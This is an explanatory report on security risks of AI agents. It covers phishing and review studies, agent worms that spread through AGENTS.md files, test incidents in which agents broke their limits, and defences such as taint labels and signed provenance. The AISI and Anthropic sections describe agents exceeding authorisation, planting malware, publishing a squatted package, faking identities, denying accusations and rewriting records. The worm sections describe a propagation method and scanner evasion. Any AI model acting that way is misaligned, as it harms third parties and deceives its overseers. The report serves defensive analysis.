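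Ordinary phishing is much easier to study, because companies regularly send their own staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of a Californian health system through eight months of such tests. The share who clicked ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. Just under 10% clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

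Click rates in other workplaces also depend heavily on the email. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found click rates of 7.0% for easy-to-spot emails and 15.0% for hard ones at a financial technology company. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues) reports that 396 of 753 staff at a Norwegian hospital (53%) clicked on a single email. An older analysis of 48 papers, *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* (Sommestad and Karlzén), put the average at 21%.

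Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails at a US university. Staff clicked on 12.5% of them and reported 5.6%, so they did neither with at least 82%. Many of those emails probably went unread. Where the system tracked openings, staff had opened only about 35%. These rates and the HAT-Lab figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the extra danger of using an agent.

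HAT-Lab's results can't be validly compared with email click or reporting rates. People in its weakest group missed 91.4% of attacks, about seven times a 12.5% click rate, but a click is a harmful act, whereas many HAT-Lab participants could miss an attack without doing anything further. The 8.6% who noticed is higher than the university's 5.6% reporting rate, but university staff had to report an email on their own initiative, while HAT-Lab asked everyone directly.

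### Does training help?

Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab as a "flight simulator" in which people experience a safe attack and learn from it. Over 90% of participants who noticed an attack with one of the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. They said this just after a study about attacks, and the researchers did not test whether anyone behaved differently later.

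Research on phishing gives good reason to doubt that people notice. In a 2024 analysis of 69 studies, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, Leiden University researchers found that training improves attitudes and knowledge but changes behaviour only minimally. In Ho's randomised trial, employees who got training after clicking on a fake email had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than those who got none. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Rozema and Davis found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports among 12,511 employees.

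*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger effect. Among more than 1,300 employees, regular fake emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. The researchers assigned employees to groups at random but acknowledge that this did not rule out every other explanation. In any such programme, click rates can fall simply because later emails are easier to spot. Ho's study avoided this problem by sending the same emails to trained and untrained staff, so its small effect is the more reliable estimate for ordinary training. Continuous practice may still work better than the brief training pages that most employees in Ho's study closed.

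### Reviewing an agent's work

Programmers checking an agent's code have a clearer duty to look for faults than HAT-Lab participants did. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six Python tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants found and fixed the error in only 28 of 71 cases (39%).

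When people missed the error, they usually felt sure of their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those cases. Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether they had fixed the error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others. Skill helped, unlike in HAT-Lab. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

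In another pair of tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure makes people careful only briefly, which would also limit the value of a one-off simulated attack.

These errors were ordinary bugs. Malicious code can be harder to find, because an attacker wants it to pass both the tests and a quick reading. Reviewers can only stop it if they look at the code, but they do sometimes succeed. The maintainer of one software project, for example, refused malicious code that an agent had submitted.

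*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard reviewing code becomes when agents speed up the writing. The study covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Developers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague can review before they become part of the product. By April 2026, the number of pull requests per developer had doubled, from 21 to 44 a month. The total had tripled because there were also more developers, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had twice as much to review.

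The company filled the gap mostly with AI review. The share of pull requests that got an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

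The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality did not drop suddenly. It is little evidence about malicious code, because people who don't notice that a package copies passwords have no reason to reverse the change that added it. Approving a change without comment also doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, since they may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong.

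The cause seems to be the volume of work more than any special trust in AI. Once He and colleagues accounted for the author, the month and the size of the change, people were about as likely to review AI-written pull requests as others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for open-source AI projects, where the rate of human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

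Using AI to review code only partly solves the problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review, but the results did not support the idea that AI reviewers remove the difficulty of reviewing a higher volume of changes. An AI reviewer can also read the same hostile text that the coding agent read. In NVIDIA's demonstration, such text kept the attacker's change out of the summary for reviewers.

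### Approving by habit

Many agents ask their user before a risky step, such as running a command. Most people say they want to keep this final decision, but they may make it without reading the prompt. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of 16 agent users read these prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to stop them from appearing. The sample is small, but software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A record of approvals may therefore not show that the user checked what they approved.

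Part of the problem is that most approval prompts show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31; some involved both. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval prompts prevent harm.

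Users who turn off permission prompts often have only one alternative, a language model that approves actions for them. They may have little or no control over that model, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). Claude Code and Codex were both using this kind of model to approve actions when they ran the planted program in the Friendly Fire demonstration.

Asking less often is more promising. Anthropic reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox, where fewer steps need approval, cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. Another approach is to narrow what a standing permission covers. The permission tool tested in *Options, Not Clicks* limits "Always Allow" to, for example, one folder or one company's email addresses, and participants chose these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave standing permission in the ordinary version. Both methods reduce what a careless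 click can do, but neither has been shown to make people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

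## How does malicious content spread from one user's agent to other people?

Malicious content spreads through anything the agent can send, post or edit in its user's name. Researchers have written instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next in laboratory tests. In the largest of these studies, an agent adopted the instructions, ran the attacker's command and passed the instructions on in 63% of trials. None of this research describes an outbreak among real users. But in July 2026, an agent in a British government test wrote its own malware and tried to persuade a real programmer to accept it.

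### When an agent writes to other people

Suppose the employee's agent can send email, and it sends the finance department the supplier comparison, including the false notice about a new document viewer. The finance staff see a message from someone they know. It comes from that person's real account, so a filter that checks the sender's address finds nothing wrong. By contrast, the emails from "Dan" that Varonis used to test an agent came from a false address.

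If the agent adds malicious content to a shared document, the content stays there for everyone who opens the file later, and nobody receives a suspicious message to report. A post in a group chat reaches every member at once. A proposed code change goes first to a reviewer and, if the reviewer accepts it, to everyone who installs the software.

Many of these recipients have agents too. The false notice works only if a person believes it, but hidden instructions can affect a colleague's agent before the colleague has read anything. That agent may have more access than the first one. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, put agents with different permissions in a shared chat. An agent that could only handle files and send messages passed the attacker's text to an agent that could run commands, which carried out the instructions in it. Restricting one agent therefore gives limited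 protection if a more powerful agent trusts its messages.

An attacker can also reach many agents through one shared source, without each victim passing the attack to the next as in a worm. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a popular add-on or a shared memory can deliver the same instructions to all its users, much as the litellm release delivered malware.

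### From email assistants to agent worms

The first well-known demonstration was Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi published in 2024 and named after a 1988 internet worm. It targeted email assistants that look up old messages when they draft a reply. The attacker sent an email instructing the assistant to copy the email's instructions into its reply. Once the reply reached the next person's mailbox, that person's assistant could find it and repeat the process.

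Morris II succeeded against simplified assistants in a test environment. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentWorm* that Morris II changed what an assistant wrote but did not take lasting control of it, and that the attack stopped once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email.

Agents now have more durable places to store an attacker's text. The personal assistant OpenClaw, for example, loads its AGENTS.md file at the start of every session and can also edit it. Zhang's team used this to build a worm that spreads in four steps:

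1. An infected agent greets a newcomer in a group chat and presents some extra instructions as routine set-up.
2. The newcomer writes them into its own AGENTS.md. One part runs the attacker's command at the start of each session, and another tells the agent to share the instructions whenever it is active in the chat.
3. At the next session, the agent loads the file and treats the instructions as its own rules.
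4. It shares them in the chat, and another agent picks them up.

The agent stays infected after the original message is gone because the malicious instructions are stored in a file. In 90 trials, the researchers restarted an infected agent five times, and the instructions were still in the file every time.

### How well did the worms spread?

Zhang and colleagues ran unmodified OpenClaw with five models, three ways of passing on the instructions and three kinds of harmful command. They ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials in all. A trial succeeded only if the agent stored the instructions, ran the command after a restart and then included the instructions in a later message. The success rate was 84% for Minimax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5.

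Repeated attempts made the attack more likely to succeed. An infected agent could try the same target three times, with up to eight turns of conversation each time. Against Kimi-K2.5, the first attempt succeeded in 22% of trials, a little over half the success rate within three attempts.

| What the infected agent shares | Success, all models | Average length of chain (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation for a malicious skill | 82% | 4.8 |
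| A link to a page with the instructions | 51% | 4.1 |
| The instructions themselves | 55% | 3.0 |

Malicious instructions spread through the shortest chains of agents when each agent had to write them out, because the wording weakened with each rephrasing. For example, an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague. A link or a skill, by contrast, leads every agent to the same text. The tests of these chains apparently used only Minimax-M2.5, the most easily fooled of the five models, so chains of other agents would probably be shorter.

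The researchers also put the malicious skill in place beforehand, so the skill figure does not reflect whether ClawHub's malware checks would have removed it. In all the trials, the agents talked through a simulated channel, without the other messages of a real chat or people who might question an assistant's request that everyone edit a settings file. Zhang's team expects the spread to be slower and less reliable in practice.

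The worm also works outside OpenClaw. An adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed assistant. Hermes scans skills before installing them. Its scanner blocked the original commands every time but passed reworded versions that did the same thing.

Zha and Wang tested three other agent platforms, which they do not name because the developers were still working on fixes. Their worm targeted a file of pending tasks that an agent checks on a schedule. Once the attacker's text was in that file, the agent read it at the next check and posted it to the chat without any human action. The infection reached three agents on each platform and also crossed from one platform to another. Zha and Wang used language models to develop wording that would survive summarising, which had shortened AgentWorm's chains. They report that this helped but give no figures.

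The paper also reports that both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied 100% of the time. Both are small and old by now, and the paper doesn't give the number of trials, so the three-platform result is more useful.

### Infected agents that show no symptoms

Agents that are blocked from running commands can still spread malicious instructions. When Zhang and colleagues blocked commands, the attacker's command never ran, but 75% of the agents still stored the instructions and 70% still passed them on. OpenClaw edits its files through a separate tool that the restriction does not cover. The owner of a restricted agent would see no damage while it infected other agents that could run commands.

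Adding a rule to AGENTS.md against changing the file at anyone else's request cut the worm's success from 65% to 37% in the four models tested. The rule helped only partly because the model gave the worm's instructions, once they were in the file, as much weight as the rule.

Running all the agent's tools in a sandbox that discards changes after each session stopped the worm completely. None of the 82 OpenClaw settings files that the researchers could read on GitHub enabled this. Those files include templates and old backups, so they are not a fair sample of OpenClaw's 40,000 or so active installations. The sandbox would also discard notes the assistant is supposed to keep, which may be one reason people leave it off.

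### When does an infection keep growing?

An infection grows if each infected agent infects, on average, more than one other. That number is the product of three things:

*contacts reached × share of contacts it passes the content to × share of those that act on it*

An agent "acts on" malicious content when it stores the content and starts passing it on. Suppose an employee's infected agent is in touch with 20 colleagues' agents before anyone cleans it. It includes the malicious instructions in messages to 30% of them, and 25% of those act on the instructions. The agent then infects an average of 20 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 1.5 others. If each newly infected agent does the same, about 21 agents have been infected after five rounds, including the first, and about 170 after ten.

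If the company holds back half of the infected messages, the result falls to 0.75, and the infection dies out after reaching about four agents on average. Halving the number of contacts, or the share of agents that act on the message, would have the same effect, so a defence doesn't have to be perfect to stop a worm. Because these figures are averages, an infection with a value above 1 can still die out early by chance. Even a fast infection slows down once most reachable agents have it.

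The spread also depends on how long each agent stays infected, because its contacts add up over time. Zhang's team assumes that people clean 5% of infected agents in each round of messages, so an infection lasts 20 rounds on average. If a worm disappeared when the session ended, each agent would have far fewer chances to pass it on.

Assuming five contacts per round, the team calculates that each infected agent would infect 4.2 others per round with Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 with Kimi-K2.5. It projects that at least 95% of 40,000 agents would end up infected whichever of the five models they used, or 37% to 58% if people cleaned half of the infected agents every round. The projection uses laboratory rates and treats all agents as identical and equally well connected. Its success rates also count only agents that ran the harmful command, although an agent can spread the worm without running it.

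Assessing each group of agents separately can miss an infection that grows because the groups infect each other. Suppose each infected mail agent infects 0.6 other mail agents and 0.5 coding agents, and each infected coding agent infects 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 mail agents. The infection would die out in either group alone, but with both groups connected, each infected agent infects 1.1 others and the infection grows. Matsuoka gives a similar example, also with made-up numbers, in which the combined figure is 1.092. Cutting the agents in that example off from outside systems and limiting what they can store lowers the figure to 0.381.

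### Has an agent worm spread outside a laboratory?

These studies include no confirmed case of such spread outside tests, but that does not show it has never happened. Both worm papers from 2026 report only closed tests on agents that the researchers ran themselves. Matsuoka reviewed evidence published up to 5 August 2026 and found no public example of a more elaborate attack, in which a hidden rule lies dormant in many agents until a later message makes them all destroy data. A simple worm could spread without a dormant rule or any data destruction, so the review does not rule out a small outbreak.

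Worms made of ordinary code are already spreading through package registries, as in the npm attacks. Agents have also picked up harmful plans from one another without any self-copying text. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face and described agents that came across an unsanctioned message board and joined the attack (METR, 2026).

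### The agent that proposed malware to a real project

In the worm experiments, a person wrote the harmful text, but an agent can also produce it (the fourth route described at the start). The clearest case is in the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to break into to find a hidden piece of data. In 10 of the 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, models took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

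Most came from one Mythos 5 agent that worked for more than 34 hours. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent searched the internet for terms from the exercise and found a GitHub project whose name happened to contain one of them. It decided that a computer inside the simulated network would automatically install updates to this project, so it could get in by adding malware to the project. The agent carried out this plan competently, although the plan was entirely mistaken.

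In a simulated network, an AI agent submitted a working bug fix to a software project with a malware installer hidden inside. The installer was designed not to run during the project's automated tests, where somebody might have noticed it. If the maintainer had accepted the first versions, they could have infected the computers of the project's developers and anyone who downloaded the finished program. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that the last version relied on an address in the simulated network, so it would not have worked elsewhere.

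The agent also targeted the people involved. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that it invented several identities and sent five file transfers in their names. Two contained malware, and the others urged the maintainer to accept and release the change. The agent also hid instructions in a bug report telling Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to download and run a script. People reading the report on GitHub's website would not have seen these instructions.

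SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how a student at the University of Texas at Dallas became suspicious, ran the code in an isolated container and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the accusation and rewrote the record of its changes. It then used a second account to pose as an independent user who had checked the code and found it clean. It waited a few minutes between posts so that the two accounts would not look coordinated. The maintainer closed the proposal anyway.

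In a separate run, Mythos 5 left the access key to a GitHub account on a public page. Agents in other runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol, found the key, took over the account and used one of its projects to leave each other instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's two unauthorised actions therefore apparently began with the key Mythos 5 had exposed.

For that reason, the figures are a poor basis for comparing the models. The Hacker News warns readers to treat 17 against 2 only as a count, because the two models may not have worked under the same conditions. By AISI's run counts, Mythos 5 broke the rules in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. But the runs were not independent if agents in one could use what agents in another had left behind.

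### How much did the test conditions matter?

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything to get online. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block requests for help with attacks. The task named the networks that agents could attack but, according to Chaos Labs, did not restrict their use of the internet or rule out deceiving people. In the two most serious runs, an error in the task had also made the intended entry point off limits.

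Willison (2026) finds it unsurprising that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. The conditions explain how an agent could reach real people, but they explain less well why it invented false identities to deceive them, which nobody had asked it to do. AISI thinks a nearly impossible task may push a model towards such methods, but it saw unauthorised behaviour in some runs where the task was set up correctly. AISI has not established how far the agent understood that the people were real.

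AISI found no evidence of harm, although the malware did run on other people's systems. It ran in the student's container, where the agent briefly had control and looked for passwords but found none. Code from another run executed in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updating service. Both kinds of container are meant to hold untrusted code. AISI could not find out whether anyone opened the five file transfers.

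The attack failed because two people looked closely at a code change, and AISI acknowledges that several cases were close. Not every code change gets that much attention; at one software company, human review fell.

### The package that reached 15 systems

A few days before AISI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a different security exercise. This time, other systems installed it. According to Sophos, the agent had found a document telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist on the public registry, and it decided to create a malicious package under that name, a tactic known as squatting.

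According to a longer assessment that Anthropic (2026) published in September, the agent had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The agent needed an email address to publish on PyPI. After failing to pay for a phone number to register an address, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of the package, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked passwords or keys, which the agent used to access a real security company's database.

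Anthropic first described this as closer to an operational failure, because the agent kept stating in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. When its researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the agent acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

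Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor missed this incident because the agent's reasoning led it to wrongly treat the environment as simulated.

### Could this happen in ordinary use?

Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because customers don't normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack and because its released products have protections that the exercise lacked. It found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the package upload and two other incidents in which its models attacked real systems. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two of these three incidents.

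Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar cases and found none as serious as the four incidents it had already identified. Those records came mainly from its own tests and training, so they provide little evidence about customers.

In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so their rate may be lower in real situations.

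Neither the AISI test nor Anthropic's exercise measures how often this happens in everyday work, where an agent has a harmless goal and its filters are on. An agent merging price lists has no reason to write malware. Gooding argues that ordinary coding agents also work from incomplete or conflicting instructions and may cross a boundary when the expected method fails. That is plausible, and the scam-site tests found agents that noticed a risk and finished the job anyway. But inventing a false reviewer is much more extreme than continuing despite a known risk.

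The two cases are more informative about the systems that receive an agent's work. The GitHub project required a person to approve the code, and the maintainer refused. PyPI let the agent publish without anyone's approval, and systems including automated scanners installed the package before PyPI removed it.

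## What should an agent record and say about where content came from?

An agent should record the address and retrieval time of everything it fetches, attach that record to anything it produces from the content, and tell its user which statements came from other sources. Software can enforce part of this with taint labels, which mark data as untrusted. In tests, label checks stopped every injected action, but the agents completed far fewer tasks, and the labels did not protect a person who only read the agent's text. Signed records of origin don't guarantee safety either, since attackers released malware in May 2026 with a valid signed record of where it was built.

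### Rules that would have prevented earlier failures

At a minimum, an agent should store, for every page and file, its source address and when it was retrieved. The time matters because content changes. For example, a company that knew when its agent had built a container image could tell whether LiteLLM's warning applied. An attacker may also register an invented web address after the agent has checked it.

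TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends logging an agent's tool calls and the resources it opens. Such a log would show that the agent read supplier B's website on Tuesday, but not which sentence of the summary came from there. The agent also has to link each claim in the summary to its source.

When an agent uses content to make a new file, it should also carry over the record of where that content came from. An agent that merges three price lists, for example, should give the new workbook the strictest origin marking of the three and store the suppliers' addresses with it, so that an investigator can trace the contents back to the suppliers.

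Copied text should look different from text the agent wrote. In Gibney's test, hidden text made a summariser report a false invoice amount. If the summariser had quoted the sentence containing that amount, the reader could have searched the email for that sentence and found nothing. Quoting would make the summary easier to check, though it would not stop the attack.

An agent should attribute the requests and warnings it passes on to their real author. Gemini repeated an email's password warning as if it came from Google. The warning would have been much less convincing if Gemini had written, "This email contains a warning about your password." But a model that is following a hidden instruction may leave out the attribution, so companies could show their own security notices in a part of the screen that the model cannot write to.

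An agent should never present a package, repository or web address as real if it has not looked it up. A package that exists may still be a squatter's, so the agent should also tell the user what it checked and what it found, such as that the package was first released nine days ago.

Agents should also report their doubts about content. When scam sites deceived the agents that Wu and colleagues tested, any concern usually appeared only in the model's reasoning. An agent that leaves out a suspicious email, as Google says Gemini may do, should tell the user which email it left out. Otherwise, a user who asked for a comparison of three suppliers could get one that covers only two and not know why.

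In the supplier example, these rules would change the agent's answer as follows.

| Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|
| You need to install the new document viewer. | A notice on supplier B's website asks customers to install a document viewer. I found no other source for this. |
| Log in to see your prices here. | This login address comes from supplier B's website. It is not on your company's list of supplier portals. |
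| The script uses a standard package for exchange rates. | The script needs a package that I have not looked up in the registry. |
| Supplier A is the cheapest. | Supplier A is the cheapest, based on price lists I downloaded this morning. |

### How taint labels work

A manipulated model may not follow any of these rules. Taint labels move part of the work to ordinary software around the model, which the attacker's text cannot persuade. Computer scientists call the general method information-flow control and have studied it since the 1970s. It has three steps:

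1. The software gives each item a trust level when it arrives.
2. Anything made from several items gets the lowest of their levels. If *z* is made from *x* and *y*, then trust(*z*) = min(trust(*x*), trust(*y*)).
3. Some actions require a minimum level. The software checks it just before the action and blocks the action or asks a person if the level is too low.

Suppose the purchasing department uses three levels, where 2 is trusted, 1 is known and 0 is unknown. Supplier A is an existing supplier, and the agent found B and C through a web search.

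| Item | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | 2 | It comes from the user |
| The company's list of supplier portals | 2 | The company maintains it |
| Supplier A's price list | 1 | It comes from a portal on the list |
| Price lists from suppliers B and C | 0 | They come from unknown websites |
| The combined spreadsheet | 0 | The lowest of 1, 0 and 0 |
| The summary and the script | 0 | The model wrote them after reading all three lists |
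| Supplier B's login link | 0 | The agent copied it from B's website |

Showing the employee a summary might require only level 0, while sending email, logging in to a portal and scheduling a script all require level 2. The agent can then show its comparison but cannot log in at supplier B's link or put the script on a server.

The agent also cannot email the comparison to a colleague, even if the employee asked it to. The model has read supplier B's website, and the software cannot tell whether hidden text there influenced the model's choice of recipient. The software has to treat everything the model proposes from then on as level 0, so one web page can stop the agent from doing most of its job.

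### Hiding untrusted text from the model that plans

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that reduces this problem. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and also records who is allowed to read it. If Ann and Ben may read one file and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a file made from both.

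FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. When the agent downloads supplier B's price list, the software stores it and shows the planning model only a placeholder. A second model, which has no tools, reads the list and extracts the prices. The software labels the prices untrusted too and stores them under another placeholder. The planning model can use that placeholder to email the prices to a colleague without seeing them itself. Because the planning model has read only trusted text, its choice of recipient remains trusted.

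In some tasks, the planning model needs information from a page, such as which supplier is cheapest, to decide which one to ask for a quote. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to a fixed set of choices, such as A, B or C. Hidden text could still lead to the wrong supplier being chosen, but it could not pass a new instruction to the planning model. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because few of the tasks needed it.

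CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from untrusted data more strictly than FIDES does. Its planning model writes the plan as code. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that this plan cannot depend on anything the agent reads later. FIDES lets the planning model look at hidden text if it has to, but then restricts what the agent may do.

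### How many tasks do the labels cost?

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings with attacks hidden in emails, files and web pages. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its label checks turned off and none with them on.

The zero is partly a result of the test's design. The researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew where the attacks would be. A company has to guess which sources attackers will use. If it trusts a supplier's portal and someone hacks that portal, the attacker's text arrives with a trusted label.

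The protection also cost many completed tasks. This table shows the percentage completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

With GPT-4o and the label checks on, the average fell from 84% to 50%. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest and highlight a 6.3% decrease, but that figure comes from a stronger model, o1, with the checks off, so it reflects only the loss from using placeholders.

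Some of this loss was intentional. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the placeholders. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so current models would probably lose fewer tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, argue that such comparisons are unfair to labels. Ordinary agents often ask a person for approval before any important action, and the tests don't count those approvals. The researchers counted them and found that, with o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding labels cut this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

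Their own system, PRUDENTIA, also tells the planning model which actions the labels will block, so the model can look for another way to do the task. Without any approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but one careless click permits all ten. An employee who vouches for a web page also may not see hidden text in it. The study assumes that people would reject every malicious action, which is doubtful given how many users approve prompts by habit.

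In a second test, on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, no attack on PRUDENTIA succeeded, while 15% to 61% of attacks on the ordinary agent did, depending on the site and model. PRUDENTIA also needed no approvals. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never needed to read untrusted text. Comparing suppliers is harder because the untrusted text contains what the employee wants to know.

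Other systems from 2026 are designed to track influence more precisely. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes two of them. NeuroTaint follows labels through models as well as ordinary software, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive details of an action. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing methods can slow agents down considerably, and that researchers still need sound rules for deciding when untrusted data can be trusted again.

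### Why a protected agent can still mislead its reader

FIDES does not check the label on an agent's final answer, because Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as "inconsequential". Their count of successful attacks also excludes those that changed only the text, without redirecting the agent or leaking data. These choices are reasonable if the aim is to protect the agent, but they miss attacks that mislead the user through text alone, such as the false notice about a document viewer or a fake password alert in an email summary.

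The agent could also send the notice to other people. One of the policies suggested for FIDES requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text in the message. If an employee asked the agent to send the comparison to the finance department, it would deliver the attacker's notice there without breaking any rule.

People can also carry out actions that the agent's software is set to block. In the original example, the employee clicked the portal link and sent the script to a colleague, who scheduled it. A label inside the agent's software would not have stopped either of them. The label would have to appear next to the link and be sent with the script, for instance as a comment on its first line.

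Most of the information needed to show where an answer's content came from already exists. FIDES labels the final answer as it does other data, and the software could check that label. Marking the untrusted parts makes more sense than blocking every untrusted answer, which would make web search useless. Where the software filled in a placeholder, it has a record of which source each passage came from and could mark the passage without relying on the model.

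One AgentDojo task shows how labels could help a reader directly. The user asks for a password reset link from their mailbox, and FIDES returns the wrong one because it cannot distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest a planning model that would return only links from trusted senders.

Labels do not help with names that the model invents. If the planning model has read only trusted text and makes up a package name, the name counts as trusted because no outside source influenced it. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover hallucinations. The agent therefore has to look up names even when they are labeled trusted.

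### What does a signed package prove?

Software registries record a package's origin in an attestation, a signed statement about its source and build process. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework defines what attestations should contain and how hard they must be to forge. The Sigstore service signs them and keeps a public log. On npm, an attestation can show that GitHub's servers built a package from a particular version of the code in a particular repository.

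Checking for attestations helps against stolen passwords and keys. The security blog AutoDoc Security Notes gives the example of Axios, a JavaScript package whose normal releases have attestations. An attacker with a stolen publishing token manually uploaded malicious versions without them. An agent that compared each new release with earlier ones could have noticed the missing attestations and refused to install those versions.

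The check failed on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. One of the packages had more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. All 84 versions had valid attestations. Unit 42 describes the wave of attacks as the first to produce malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance, and says the attackers did not need a stolen password or key.

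Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* explains how attackers got TanStack's own release system to build malware. They copied one of the project's repositories, added malicious code and proposed a change to the original. This let them plant files in a cache, a store of files that GitHub's servers reuse to save time. When the release process ran, it used the planted files and published the malware. The packages' attestations correctly stated which repository and process had produced them, but did not cover what was in the cache.

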